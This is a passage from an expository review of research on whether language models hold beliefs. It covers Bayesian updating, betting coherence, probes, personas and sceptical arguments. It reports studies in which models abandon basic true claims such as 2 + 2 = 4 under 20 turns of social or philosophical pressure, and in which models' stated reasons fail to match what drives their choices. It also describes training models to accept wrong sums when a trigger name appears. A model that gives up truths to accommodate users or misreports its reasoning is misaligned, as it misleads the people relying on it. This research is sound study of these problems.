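Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, found much less coherence in seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model some of a patient's measurements, obtained its probability that the patient had diabetes, then revealed more measurements and obtained a new probability. They also asked how likely the new measurements would be with and without diabetes. Under Bayes' rule, these figures determine what the new probability should be. If the first probability is 0.3 and the new measurements are twice as likely with diabetes, the second should be

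(0.3 × 2) / (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.46

The models' second probabilities typically missed the calculated figure by between 24 percentage points (Llama 3.1 8B) and 50 (Gemini 2.5 Flash). In every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, despite the extra information. However, *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* (2026) reports that models' rule-of-thumb updates often led to better results than exact Bayesian updates, because the probabilities used in the exact calculation were poor.

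Pal and colleagues also let models bet on future events at odds from a forecasting market. Each model bet on the side its own probability favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side. The models saw the market's probability only when they bet, so they may have revised their own estimates. But a model that moved partway towards the market's figure should still have bet on the same side, just a smaller amount. When the researchers changed how the models should value their winnings, the models still bet on the same side as before 85% to 90% of the time. So the models seem to have had some stable basis for betting that their stated probabilities did not capture.

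A language model's stated reasons can also differ from what seems to drive its choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety and two other attributes. A simple statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones. But the attribute a language model named as most important was also the most important in the statistical model only 61% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be errors in the statistical model, which is only a reconstruction of how the choices were made. Freedman and Toni call this pattern "superficial belief", meaning that the choices are orderly but the language model can report what drives them only imperfectly.

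Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models would hold on to basic claims, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain, through 20 turns of pressure. The pressure included appeals to friendship and arguments that a model can't know anything, but no evidence against the claims. All eight models available in October 2025 eventually gave in. Some of their successors in February 2026 resisted appeals to friendship that had worked before, but philosophical arguments about their training still led them to withdraw claims.

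These results show that pressure can make a model abandon a basic claim, but not how often it does so. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and recorded a failure at a given turn if the model gave way in any of the five. They also counted suspending judgement as giving way. They did not run the same test on people, who might also say "fine, the Earth is flat" to end an argument. If a truth probe still classified "2 + 2 = 5" as false while the model wrote it, the model would probably be accommodating the user. However, Lampinen and colleagues found that a conversation can also change a probe's scores on the topic under discussion.

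The behavioural studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Pal and colleagues tested older models, and Smolin and Wilder also found weak models incoherent. Pal and colleagues also used a stricter test, comparing each bet with the model's stated probability. Smolin and Wilder let the decision threshold vary between prompts, so a model that accepted bets only at unusually good odds could still count as coherent.

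The remaining disagreement is about stability. Smolin and Wilder asked about each case in separate prompts, while Sokol and colleagues pushed a model to change its answer within one conversation. A model could do well on the first test and badly on the second. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether belief requires stability over time, but Schwitzgebel's view requires the pattern of dispositions to hold robustly across situations.

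### Whose belief is it?

Even if a probe's reading counts as a belief, the belief may not belong to the model itself, meaning the weights that are the same in every conversation. It could instead belong to an instance, meaning the weights plus the text of one conversation, to the assistant character that a chat model plays, or to the supposed author of the text.

The simplest version of the author explanation doesn't fit the evidence. Someone who sincerely writes "The city of Paris is in Japan" believes it, so a probe for the author's belief should label the sentence true. Probes label it false, even when it is the entire prompt. They could still be detecting what a typical author believes, but that would be common opinion. Schouten and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily separate a model's beliefs from commonly held ones.

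Models can also represent what a particular character believes. *Truth-value judgment in language models* describes experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which linear probes decoded both what the main character of a story believes and what someone who knows all the facts would believe. The belief a probe detects can therefore depend on whose point of view the researchers used to label its training data.

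The evidence is mixed on whether probe scores change with the character a model is playing. In the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues replayed, scores for claims about AI consciousness switched with the role. But when Mallen and colleagues trained models to accept wrong sums if the prompt included the name "Bob", probes in the middle layers still mostly tracked the correct answers, perhaps because the name came after the sum.

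A better test would assign the role before showing the statement. Researchers could tell a model that it is Bob, who always gives answers whose first digit is one too high, and then show it "37 + 15 = 62". If the probe labelled the sum true, its reading would reflect what Bob treats as true. If the probe labelled the sum false while the model, as Bob, accepted it, the reading would be a better candidate for a belief that the model holds in any role.

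For uncertain questions, beliefs seem to belong partly to the individual instance of a model. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 each reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An instance's answers also predicted its own other answers better than they predicted those of an instance that had reasoned differently, though they usually predicted both to some extent. Instances would presumably differ much less about where Paris is, because they all learned that fact in the same training.

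Wilder asks whether a model that takes on different personas is an agent with its own beliefs or a platform that simulates agents with different beliefs. For an interpretationist, attributing one belief to a character and another to the model may both be correct, if the first best predicts what the model says in that role and the second best predicts how it behaves across roles.

### Does a text predictor need beliefs?

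Some sceptics think it is a mistake to attribute beliefs to language models at all. In *Talking about Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan argues that a language model on its own doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". On this view, the model outputs "France" after "The city of Paris is in" because that word is likely to come next, and attributing a belief about Paris to the model adds nothing to the explanation.

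Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how a model achieves it. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people form true beliefs about at least some things because doing so helped. Predicting text could likewise lead a model to track truth, and the work on truth co-occurrence suggests one way this might happen. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) also criticize arguments meant to debunk the idea that language models have minds.

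An interpretationist can add that "it predicts text" is true of every language model but is little help in predicting what a particular one will do. In the game Werewolf, for example, we can't use that description to predict whether a model will vote to eliminate a certain player, but we can predict this fairly accurately from the degree of belief we infer from its other answers.

These replies show that predicting text is compatible with having beliefs, but they don't show that any model has them. A sceptic can object that a signal for a mismatch between a stated answer and an expected one would separate many true statements from false ones without being a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines both internal representations and dispositions to act, and a sceptic could fairly ask for evidence of both. Suppose a model is given "37 + 15 = 54" and its activation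 falls on the false side. If the only effect is that the model predicts more mistakes later in the text, the signal is closer to an assessment of the writer. The signal functions more like a belief if it also keeps the model from using 54 when working out a bill.
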